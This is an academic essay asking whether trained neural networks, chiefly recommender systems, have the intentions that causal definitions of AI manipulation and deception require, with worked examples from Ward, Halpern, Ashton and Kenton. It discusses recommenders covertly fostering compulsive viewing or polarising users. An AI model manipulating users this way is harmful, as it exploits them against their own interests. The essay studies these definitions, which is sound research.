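# Whether trained neural networks have the intentions that causal definitions assume

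## Why does intention matter for defining manipulation and deception by AI?

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, without forcing her or openly giving her reasons. Deception is related, but works through false belief. When philosophers and computer scientists define either one for artificial intelligence (AI), they often require that the system intended the effect it had. The condition is familiar from human cases. A colleague who lets slip a rumour that ruins your evening hasn't manipulated you unless she intended some such effect. It is much less clear what would satisfy the condition in an AI system. The formal accounts of intention come from the theory of causal models and rational choice, while most of the systems in question are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training.

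Recommender systems make a good test case. They select the next video, post or product for each user, generally based on what that user watched or clicked before. Suppose one keeps a teenager watching until two in the morning by sending her clips that she finds hard to leave. European regulators suspect TikTok of something like this. In February 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender may lead to compulsive behaviour (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In November, it preliminarily found that the more a user interacts with a type of content, including videos about sadness or body image, the more of it TikTok's main feed recommends (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 2026). The feed also reportedly prioritises viewing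 time over users' stated wish to see less of something (Qazinform, *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*). TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

A regulator who holds platforms responsible for their effects on users doesn't need to decide whether the teenager's late night was manipulation or an accident. A campaigner can attribute the intention to the company, as Ava Lee of People vs Big Tech did when she said that TikTok's design "is not an accident, it's a business model" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*, 2026). But suppose that nobody at the company wanted compulsive use, and that the recommender learned to encourage it because it increases watch time. Then either the system itself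 manipulated the teenager, or there was no manipulation and the late night was an accident.

A person may watch a video only because it was eye-catching, with no preference for others like it. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that a recommender with only behavioural signals cannot distinguish this from liking the video. Such a system could hardly aim at compulsion rather than enjoyment unless it detected the difference in some other way. It might still aim to get people to watch, whether from compulsion or enjoyment.

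### Four elements of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend, and adds that designers remain responsible for safety. The paper describes four elements from which a definition of manipulation could be built (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but does not settle on a single definition.

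Training contains an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve the system's training score, by raising its reward or lowering its loss. If a recommender is rewarded for watch time, and users in a low mood watch longer, then training contains an incentive to lower their mood. Researchers often look for incentives by drawing a diagram of the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the quantity that training rewards. An incentive to control a user's opinions, for example, appears as a path from the choice of posts through her opinions to her clicks. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a precise version of this test. It also gives a way to remove the incentive, which is to reward the system for predicted clicks in such a way that changing the user's opinions no longer improves its score. The recommender still has an incentive to deliver content she wants.

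Incentives also depend on the period over which training scores a system's results. Addiction takes more than one video to develop, so a recommender has less to gain from gradually making users addicted if training scores each video separately than if it scores results over months. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender, trained by trial and error on a sequence of recommendations, polarised its users early on so that its later recommendations would succeed more consistently. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that a learning algorithm can find such a strategy, but not how often deployed recommenders do.

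Carroll and colleagues cautiously define intent as present if "the system can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, interpret intent in purely behavioural terms, so the computation inside the system doesn't matter as long as the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive. The usual account of deception also requires intent, because the deceiver must intend to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false.

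Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the attempt persuasion if she knows about it and assents, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't assent. This division seems too simple, because the victim of a guilt trip, an example from Franklin and colleagues, may see what is going on and still be manipulated. The objection matters less for recommenders, because few users have any idea how a feed works.

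Harm is the element that makes manipulation worth preventing, and it is also the hardest to define without taking sides. One approach is to compare how the person fared with how they would have fared if the system had not acted. The result depends on the alternative chosen, which for someone scrolling at two in the morning could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. But a definition that leaves harm out is too broad. It would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so as to change what students believe about algebra.

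### Why an incentive is not yet an intention

Training can give a system an incentive that it never acts on. Carroll and colleagues list the reasons: too little data, too little training, a model with too little capacity, or training that ends at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. For example, showing compulsive clips may be the best way to raise watch time, but a recommender might have learned only to show football highlights to football fans. Inferring manipulation from the incentive alone would wrongly attribute to the recommender a strategy it never learned.

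A network can also behave manipulatively without any incentive to do so. One with random starting weights could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way before any incentive had shaped it. More realistically, a language model can pick up manipulative turns of phrase from the human text it learns to imitate. Its objective of predicting text does not involve influencing people, so one has to look in the training data for the source of the behaviour.

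An incentive to manipulate is therefore different from an intent to manipulate. Intent is hard to measure, there is no agreement on how much of it is enough, and at least one earlier definition of manipulation by language agents leaves it out. Carroll and colleagues use an example to argue for keeping it. Many learning systems sometimes act at random during training to discover what works. Suppose one of these random choices sends a run of weight-loss videos to a girl with an eating disorder. She doesn't know why they appeared, they harm her, and she watches longer, which is what training rewards. A definition without intent would count this as manipulation because it is covert, harmful and incentivised, even though the system seems to have done it by accident.

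The case shows that the three-element definition is missing something, but not quite that the missing element is intent. A weaker condition, that the behaviour recur, would already exclude one evening's bad luck. Recurrence isn't enough, though. A recommender might have learned to favour short clips because, in its training data, people on slow connections gave up on long ones. If short clips also turn out to be habit-forming, the system now serves habit-forming material every night, covertly and harmfully. The habit would raise its reward, but it played no part in how the behaviour came about. Intent is supposed to add the requirement that the system behaves as it does *because of* the effect on the user. Most of the difficulty lies in saying what "because" means for a machine.

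### Causal models and choice

The formal answers start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with functions that specify how each depends on others. For the recommender, three variables are enough: the clip it shows, the user's mood and the minutes she goes on watching. Mood depends on the clip, and the minutes depend on both. An intervention sets a variable, or the function that determines it, from outside the model, and the effects are then computed. For example, fixing her mood at "calm" whatever the clip and recomputing the minutes shows how much of the clip's effect on her watching time came through her mood.

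A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, in this case from a viewing history to the next clip. Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is for an agent. The expected utility of a policy π is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how probable the policy makes them:

EU(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) · u(*o*)

Suppose a recommender's utility is the number of minutes a user watches. If it shows compulsive clips, the user watches for 120 minutes half the time and closes the app in disgust after 20 minutes the other half, so the expected utility is 70. A varied feed reliably yields 60. An agent that calculates this from its causal model and maximizes expected utility will choose the compulsive clips in order to get the extra watching. If all recommenders worked like this, it would be fairly easy to tell what they intend.

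### How training produces a policy

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training adjusts them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on some examples; a reward is a number that measures how well its action turned out. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and then moves each weight a small step that way:

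θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times. Training on rewards works similarly, with steps that make well-rewarded outputs more probable.

*OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system of this sort at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Its loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the item the user turned to next, or to a short rationale for that choice. The network identifies each item by a short sequence of code tokens, and a later stage of training uses a reward that counts how many of the right tokens appear, in the right positions, in the best of several candidates. Neither the loss nor the reward includes watch time, but the engineers use it to judge the system. In a one-week test on 1.29% of traffic,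 the system raised the time users spent in the app by 0.159%, which the developers consider substantial. This can make an incentive to manipulate hard to find. Carroll and colleagues warn that the outer loop of retraining and tuning may itself push recommenders towards manipulative strategies, even where the loss covers only the next step.

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the policy is the input-output function that they determine. The feed can still change from one hour to the next. If the teenager watches three diet videos, her history changes, and the same function returns different clips. When the company retrains the network on new logs, as Kuaishou does daily, the function itself changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) calls the result a policy-update effect, meaning that the feed changes because the system has learned from users'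 responses. A user would have trouble telling these two kinds of change apart.

Some language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OneRec-Think writes a paragraph about the user's interests and then makes a recommendation. It is uncertain how much the paragraph contributes to the recommendation. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind the same family of recommenders, acknowledges that the team's earlier reasoning models did not do significantly better with written reasoning than without it. The text can also be wrong about the user. *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (2026) presents a case in which OneRec-Think treated the item it was supposed to predict as something the user had already seen.

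### Where the intention might be

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) begins by stating that agents are "systems that optimize an objective function in an environment". This is ambiguous for a trained recommender. Gradient descent optimises something when it adjusts the weights, but it doesn't follow that the finished network optimises anything when it selects a clip.

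The definitions of intention need an answer to this question. According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), roughly, an agent intends the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. The agent with the two feeds fits this description because it chose by comparing 70 with 60. A trained network might show the same clips to the same teenager, but its policy came from a long series of small changes to its weights, each of which improved a score. Training may have given it something like a causal model and a preference for long sessions, or it may have learned a set of associations between viewing histories and clips and never compare outcomes. We can't tell which from the clips alone, and Carroll and colleagues note that whatever model of the world such systems have is often implicit and hard to access.

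Researchers could look for the missing intention in four places. The first is the training process, which selected the policy by its results, or at least by its scores. The second is the trained policy's behaviour. Researchers could check whether the recommender would stop sending compulsive clips if the teenager were going to watch until two in the morning anyway. The third is the network's internal representations, where they might find a state that stands for her staying up and affects which clip comes next. The fourth is the system's written reasoning, if it produces any, which may or may not mention keeping her awake.

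The reason training favoured a behaviour can differ from what the finished network responds to, what it represents and what it writes. Training may have favoured compulsive clips because they increased viewing. The finished network may keep sending them whether or not they still have that effect, have no representation of the teenager's bedtime, and write a pleasant paragraph about her interest in dance.

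## What do the causal definitions of intention assume about an agent?

Most causal definitions of intention formalize the same test, which is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have acted had that outcome been going to happen anyway. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She wouldn't water them if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. The watering also leaves a wet patch on the path, but she would still water the plants if the path were going to get wet anyway, so she doesn't intend the wet patch.

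The test depends on what an agent would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. We could ask Alice what she would do. In the mathematical version, we take what the agent believes and wants, suppose that some outcome is certain, and calculate which action would then be best. We learn something about Alice from this only if she does roughly what we calculate to be best.

### Beliefs, utilities and purposes

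*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by its probabilities and utilities. The agent may be unsure which causal model of the world is true and what the setting is, meaning the values of all the model's random background variables. It assigns a probability to each combination of model and setting. It also assigns a utility to each world, meaning each complete assignment of values to the remaining variables.

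On this account, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and could not have expected more utility from any alternative. Someone who had an epileptic seizure had no alternative, so she didn't intend the seizure.

It is harder to define what an action was for. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, and doesn't expect to go to jail. If he gains 100 units of utility from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, Alice's test correctly implies that he intends only Rufus's death, because he wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but would still plant it if Sibella were. If he instead gains 50 units from each death, he would still plant the bomb if either one of them were going to die anyway, because he would gain 50 from killing the other. The test then implies that he intends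 neither death, although he wants both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by testing sets of outcomes. If both deaths are certain, Louis gets 100 whether or not he plants the bomb, so he no longer has a reason to plant it. If only one death is certain, he still has a reason. An agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a smallest set whose outcomes, if certain, would remove the agent's reason to act. The set has to be as small as possible because otherwise any variable could be added to it and count as intended. In the original story, making Rufus's death certain is enough to remove the motive, so the smallest set doesn't include Sibella's death.

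So far, the definition covers which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to have. A surgeon who removes part of a lung to save a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible given the action, and no other possible value would give the agent higher expected utility. They note that this sounds odd when the outcome is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the $5 million top prize, but we wouldn't usually say that she intends to win it, and she would presumably be happy with a smaller prize.

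Another problem is how much the utility function has to cover. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the definition to a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. He gets 100 units of utility from the payout, 1 from going shopping instead of planting the bomb, and a negative amount from the deaths of the people on board. If the payout were certain, he would do better to go shopping, which would give him 101. By the definition, he therefore intends the payout and not the deaths. But this comparison involves a world where the insurer pays for a plane that never exploded. Ashton questions whether an agent should have a utility for an impossible combination like this, and suspects that a utility function covering it would implicitly contain causal information.

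I don't think this objection would clear any human bomber of intent, since he can easily imagine getting the money without the bombing. The objection is stronger for a neural network, which learns from combinations of actions and outcomes that occurred. A recommender trained on viewing logs has no examples of users who were certain to finish a film whatever it showed them.

The verdict also depends on which variables the causal model contains. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest that the single variable suits someone who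 can't imagine the collision without the death. The same problem arises for the recommender that keeps a teenager up until two in the morning. If viewing time and lost sleep are separate variables, a recommender that maximises viewing time intends the viewing but not the lost sleep. If the model has only the variable "up late watching", the recommender intends the teenager to be up late watching. A person's own concepts might settle which model is right for her, but a neural network does not come with a list of variables.

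### What a court would want to know

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, partly because he expects courts to have to judge cases about harmful algorithms before legislators have written laws for them. The law distinguishes direct intent, where the result is the aim of the action or a means to it, from oblique intent, where the result is a practically certain side effect. A man who blows up a plane in flight for the insurance directly intends to collect the money. He only obliquely intends the deaths of the people on board, but an English court can still convict him of murder.

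Ashton derives twelve conditions for a definition of intent from the case law. An agent can intend a result only if it is aware of the result, or could be, and is free to act otherwise. It must also act. A person who daydreams about winning the lottery doesn't intend to win until she buys a ticket. The action must cause the result, and the agent must foresee that it will. Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view of the world, even if that view is mistaken.

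An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, whether or not he succeeds. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. In 1960, for example, an English court found that a man who had bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. Very likely side effects count as obliquely intended. To intend a result of future actions, an agent must be committed to those actions. The intention must exist when the agent acts, so a court can't infer it from what happened afterwards.

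Ashton's own definition of direct intent requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The agent meets the last requirement explicitly if it wants the result, and implicitly if, by its own estimate, some alternative was less likely to produce it. Ashton defends the implicit form by arguing that courts already use it. If a man picks up a gun he knows to be loaded, points it at another man's head and fires, a court can conclude that he aimed to kill without a theory of his utilities.

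The implicit form seems much too broad, though. Ward and colleagues imagine that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob foresaw the loss of the car, and leaving the garage alone would have made that loss less likely. Taken literally, the implicit form counts the loss as directly intended, along with almost any other side effect that Bob foresaw and could have avoided. Few such side effects are then left to count as only obliquely intended. Similarly, a recommender would intend every foreseen effect of a feed that a different feed would have made less likely.

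Ashton's definition requires only that the agent prefer at least one state to others, not that it assign a utility to every possible world. It also requires the agent to estimate what its actions will cause. Ashton is optimistic that such estimates are easier to check in machines than in people. He quotes a trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and answers that one can look inside an algorithm. But he concedes that the algorithm may contain no prediction. Some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, have mastered games at superhuman level without explicitly predicting the results of their moves. He thinks these "model-free" systems still plan implicitly, because the rewards they expect carry information about later states.

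The same goes for oblique intent. Ashton's formal definition, in the paper about the plane, counts a side effect as obliquely intended if it is likely enough, either overall or when the agent achieves its purpose. A bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding probably kills nobody, but the passengers die whenever the owner collects the insurance, so their deaths count as obliquely intended. This second test doesn't use the agent's utilities. A lawyer might use it to argue that the recommender obliquely intended the lost sleep, but she would still have to show that the recommender had some other purpose and that, by its own estimates, achieving that purpose was likely to come with lost sleep.

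### Intention as the reason for a policy

Ward and colleagues again use utilities to define the intention with which an agent follows a policy. They use a structural causal influence model, a causal model that marks some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. For what they call subjective intention, this model represents the world as the agent believes it is. Suppose a man on his way to murder his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people. He didn't intend to kill either of them with the car.

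The definition compares the policy the agent follows, π, with an alternative, π̂. The alternative comes from a reference set, which contains policies that the agent could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes some outcomes in the actual setting if there is a set of variables **Y** that includes those outcomes, and a collection of settings **W** that includes the actual one for each of them, such that

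EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; **Y** as under π in **W**)

and no smaller **Y** or **W** would make this true. The left side is the expected utility of the policy the agent follows. The right side is what the alternative would yield if, in the settings **W**, the variables **Y** took the values they would have had under π. Everywhere else, they vary as usual. If the right side is at least as large, the agent has nothing left to gain by preferring π to π̂, so **Y** in **W** was its reason for preferring it.

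**Y** can contain more than the outcome in question because agents often have several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Any two of these benefits would be worth the money to her, but one alone would not. If one were certain anyway, she would still give to get the other two. If two were certain, giving would add only the third, and she would keep her money. So a smallest **Y** contains two benefits. Any two will do, so each of the three belongs to some smallest **Y** and is intended. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, and requiring **Y** to be as small as possible keeps the newsletter out of it.

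Minimizing the set of settings **W** excludes lucky outcomes from what an agent intentionally causes, just as **Y** excludes side effects. For example, a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which lies east of them in some settings and west in others. When it lies east, he intentionally causes them to go east. In some settings the signal never arrives, and a submarine picks a direction at random and runs into the mines. The spy didn't intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did, so making **W** as small as possible removes such settings. Ward and colleagues prove a more general result: if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, so it can't intend what it believes it cannot influence.

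### The recommender, with numbers

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a simple recommender. A user wants to see either comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches her preference or is addictive. The recommender gets utility 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

Suppose it always shows addictive content. She always watches, so the expected utility is 1. A recommender that always showed comedy would get 0.5, because she would watch only in the comedy setting:

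0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

If she were certain to watch in the drama setting too, "always comedy" would also get 1. The inequality then holds, but it fails if nothing is certain. The recommender therefore intentionally causes her to watch in the drama setting. At least by this comparison, it doesn't intentionally cause her to watch in the comedy setting, because "always comedy" would have got her to watch there too. Comparisons with other alternatives give other results.

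| Alternative to the addictive policy | Its expected utility | Where watching must be certain for it to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | Drama setting |
| Always drama | 0.5 | Comedy setting |
| Always the genre she doesn't want | 0 | Both settings |
| The genre she wants (the "helpful" policy) | 1 | Nowhere |

The last column also gives the settings in which the recommender intends her to watch. If the helpful policy is the only alternative, the inequality holds even when nothing is made certain, so the smallest **Y** is empty. The recommender had no reason to prefer addictive content to helpful content, and under the definition it has no intention.

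This depends on the helpful policy being perfect. Suppose it misjudged her preference one time in ten, for reasons beyond the recommender's control. The helpful policy's expected utility would be 0.9, and it would match the addictive policy only if she were certain to watch in the misjudged cases too. The recommender would then intentionally cause her to watch in just those cases.

An intention to get her to watch is not enough to show manipulation. The helpful policy also has an expected utility of 1, and comparing it with "always comedy" shows that a recommender that gives her the drama she wants also intentionally causes her to watch it. Separating the two policies requires a more detailed model. Suppose addictive content makes her watch by producing a craving, and the model includes a variable for the craving. If the craving were certain in the drama setting, "always comedy" would again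 reach an expected utility of 1, so the recommender with the addictive policy intends the craving as a means. The helpful policy produces no craving, so the craving would be the basis for an accusation of manipulation.

The same example shows what Ward and colleagues think is wrong with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending to bring about an outcome. Suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which nobody can influence, and that this is worth 3 units to the recommender, more than when she is awake. Falling asleep is then the best value that her watching variable can take. By the earlier definition, the recommender intends to bring about the sleeping, although it can do nothing to cause it. It doesn't intend to bring about ordinary watching, although that is why it shows addictive content, because ordinary watching isn't the best possible outcome.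 By Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender intends to bring about ordinary watching but not the sleeping. She would fall asleep under any policy, so the settings where this happens never enter the smallest **W**.

One could try to fix the older definition by counting every reasonably good outcome, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest for the lottery. The definition would then include ordinary watching again, but it would still include the sleeping, so it needs to account for influence as well as value.

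### Intended rather than what?

Under this definition, the addictive recommender intends the user to watch when the alternative is "always comedy" but not when the alternative is the helpful policy, even though the recommender is the same in both cases. This dependence on the alternative seems right for reasons in general, since a reason to do something is usually a reason to do it rather than something else.

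In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. If the alternative was no job, staying at home would have been at least as good only if the job brought him neither the money nor his girlfriend's admiration, so he intends both. If everyone expected him to take the job his parents liked, only his girlfriend's admiration explains his choice, because he would have earned the $1,000 either way.

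The definitions also allow moral considerations to influence which alternatives are in the reference set. For example, someone can save two strangers and ruin his new shoes, save a third stranger and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves the third. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save that person, but if the reference set includes the more admirable option of saving two, he also intends to protect his shoes. So whether he intended to protect them depends in part on what an observer thinks he should have considered.

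The definitions also treat the reference set differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best alternative in the set, so one equally good alternative rules out the intention. Ward and colleagues need only one alternative for which the test succeeds. If the set contains all the policies in the table, the addictive recommender intends her to watch by their definition. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, applied to policies, it doesn't intend to affect anything, because the helpful policy does just as well. People could therefore disagree about a recommender's intentions only because their definitions treat the reference set differently.

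For people, a sensible reference set often consists of the options that they considered or that others expected of them. It's unclear what the set should contain for a trained network. If it contains every policy that the same network could follow with different weights, it includes policies that show football to people who hate it, and compared with those, practically any feed intentionally causes its users to watch. The set could instead contain the policies that the network passed through during training, a chronological feed, or the policies that the engineers recently tested. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but none is obviously what the network "could have followed instead".

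### What the definitions take for granted

The reference set reflects a wider assumption that the agent has options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices, and leave aside whether agents in a deterministic world could ever do otherwise. That's reasonable in an account of human blame, but a trained network without a random element always returns the same clip for the same viewing history. It could have returned a different clip only if the history or its weights had been different.

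The agent also needs a causal model of its own. The recommender, for example, must represent the user's preference, the content and the watching in a way that yields a result when we hold the watching fixed and change the content. Associations aren't enough, because a network might learn that people who see a certain clip tend to stay for an hour without distinguishing clips that keep people there from clips shown to people who would have stayed anyway.

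The definitions also assume that the agent has a utility function. In the example, Ward and colleagues stipulate that the recommender gets a utility of 1 when the user watches. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is the reward or loss from training. But an engineer specified that function, and it isn't clear that the trained network values the same thing, or values anything.

Finally, the agent must choose by maximising expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need this to work out what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference. They acknowledge that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, that building them takes considerable computation, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. Ward and colleagues likewise say that their account assumes a system that uses a causal model in a robustly optimal way, and that it is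 unclear how far language models do this. They also offer a behavioural definition, which they prove equivalent to the subjective one for agents that adapt optimally to every change.

People don't meet these conditions perfectly either. The man choosing a job hasn't assigned 3 units to his girlfriend's admiration, but he knows roughly what would happen if he took the other job, and he'd probably reconsider if she turned out not to care. The definitions idealise something people recognisably have. Researchers dispute whether a trained network has anything comparable to idealise.

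### A network that nobody trained

Suppose the network with random starting weights, which happens to behave manipulatively, shows addictive content to every user. Nobody has trained it, and its output has never depended on how long anyone watched.

In the inequality, the addictive policy has expected utility 1 and "always comedy" has 0.5, which rises to 1 if the user is certain to watch in the drama setting. The random network therefore intentionally causes her to watch, just as the original recommender did. The calculation uses the policy, the alternatives, the causal model and the utility, but not how the policy came about.

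I think the random network has no beliefs and no utility, so the definition doesn't apply to it. But the definition's assumptions rule it out, not the inequality. Someone had to supply the causal model and the utility before doing the calculation. If we supply them to a trained recommender because they describe its environment and its reward, we can do the same for the random network. If instead they have to be present in the system, we need evidence that training put them there, which the inequality can't provide.

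Ashton's definition excludes this network because it foresees nothing, which is again a claim about what is inside the system. Ashton also doubts that a learning algorithm intends the results of actions it tries at random in order to explore, but that doubt doesn't apply here. Although the network's weights are random, it follows a fixed rule once they exist, and someone who knew them could predict every recommendation.

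A similar problem arises with people. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who could save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He wanted to survive, and letting go helps him do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle the case by saying that the climber had no alternative at the moment his grip failed. This gives the right verdict, but only because they already know that he didn't choose to let go. The utilities would be the same if he had deliberately dropped his companion.

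If we say that the random network also had no alternatives, then a trained network with fixed weights doesn't seem to have any either. Any relevant difference between them must lie in how the trained network got its policy or in what training built inside it. So anyone who says that a recommender chose its policy to increase watch time has to justify the word "chose" separately.

### Which choice does the model describe?

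The models that Ward and colleagues use have a single decision, but they can still represent a recommender that makes thousands of recommendations, each of which affects what it observes next. Researchers usually represent such a process as a series of states, actions and rewards. Ward and colleagues treat the choice of the whole policy as the single decision. The agent chooses one rule at the start that covers every viewing history it might encounter, and everything afterwards follows from that rule and the environment.

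Treating an agent as having chosen its policy raises no mathematical problem, and it helps the theory meet Ashton's requirement that an agent be committed to the future actions through which it intends a result. Ward and colleagues point out that an agent that has chosen a policy is committed to whatever the policy prescribes. Ashton suggests that an algorithm deployed with a fixed policy arguably has such a commitment.

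But a person who adopts a policy, such as never lending money to relatives, may have thought about other policies and what they would lead to. The recommender doesn't make the choice that the model describes while it is in use. It returns one clip after another without comparing "always addictive" with "always comedy". If anything chose its policy over the alternatives because of the results, that happened before the teenager opened the app, while the weights could still change.

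## Does the intention belong to the training process?

Training consisted of showing people clips, measuring how long they watched, and adjusting the network's weights accordingly. So perhaps the training process had the intention, and the finished network only carries it out.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer the most precise grounds for this idea in *Discovering Agents*. They wanted a way to find out by experiment which parts of a system are agents, because analysts usually just assume an answer when they draw their diagrams. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will stay the same size if someone widens the pipe, because its size never depended on whether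 it blocked the water.

### The mouse and the thermostat

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

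and if it chooses left, 0.30. It goes right. Now suppose that the cheese lies on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

Kenton and colleagues explain how the mouse could know by imagining that it is put in the grid repeatedly and learns from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention changes the rule for placing the cheese in every round, and the mouse settles into a new habit. An object-level intervention moves the cheese in a single round after the habit has formed. The mouse then goes the wrong way, but this doesn't count against its being an agent, because it had no chance to adapt.

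Further interventions show what the mouse is trying to get. If the ice made the mouse slide the wrong way three times out of four, it would head left in order to end up on the right. But if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. It adapts to the cheese rule even though nothing further depends on the cheese, so getting the cheese is its utility.

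A thermostat fails the test for agency because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Most learned policies would change only if someone retrained them in the altered environment, so the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally is not. A network that has learned to adjust to new circumstances while its weights stay fixed could be an exception.

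### Retraining the recommender

Kenton and colleagues define agency rather than intention, but they suggest using this kind of adaptation to test whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way. Their test is easy to combine with the question about Alice, who wouldn't water her plants if they were going to grow anyway. For a training process, we restart training from the same weights, guarantee the outcome in every episode, and see whether the same policy comes out. If it doesn't, training produced the original policy for the sake of that outcome.

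Take again the recommender that chooses between comedy, drama and addictive clips, with a reward of 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if she doesn't. One common way to train it is to follow the policy gradient, which changes the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here J is the expected reward, R the reward received, and π(*a* | *s*) the probability of showing clip *a* to viewer *s*. In the simplest case, the network has one adjustable score for each kind of clip and viewer, and converts the scores into probabilities by the usual formula (the softmax). Each score then changes in proportion to

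π(*a*) · (r(*a*) − r̄)

where r(*a*) is the reward for clip *a* and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Suppose the viewer wants drama and the recommender starts by showing each kind of clip a third of the time. Drama and addictive clips earn 1 and comedy earns 0, so the average is 2/3. The scores for drama and addictive clips each rise by 1/9, and the score for comedy falls by 2/9.

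Now guarantee that she watches. Every clip earns 1, the average is 1, and every score changes by zero. The same is true for any network and any constant reward *c*:

E[*c* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)] = *c* · ∇ Σ π(*a* | *s*) = *c* · ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. On average, training leaves the policy where it started. Individual updates still push up whichever clip the system happened to show, so the policy can wander at random. Engineers usually subtract the average reward first to reduce this noise, and then every update is zero. If ordinary training yields a recommender that shows everyone addictive clips, and training with guaranteed watching yields one that still picks at random, then training "intended" the watching.

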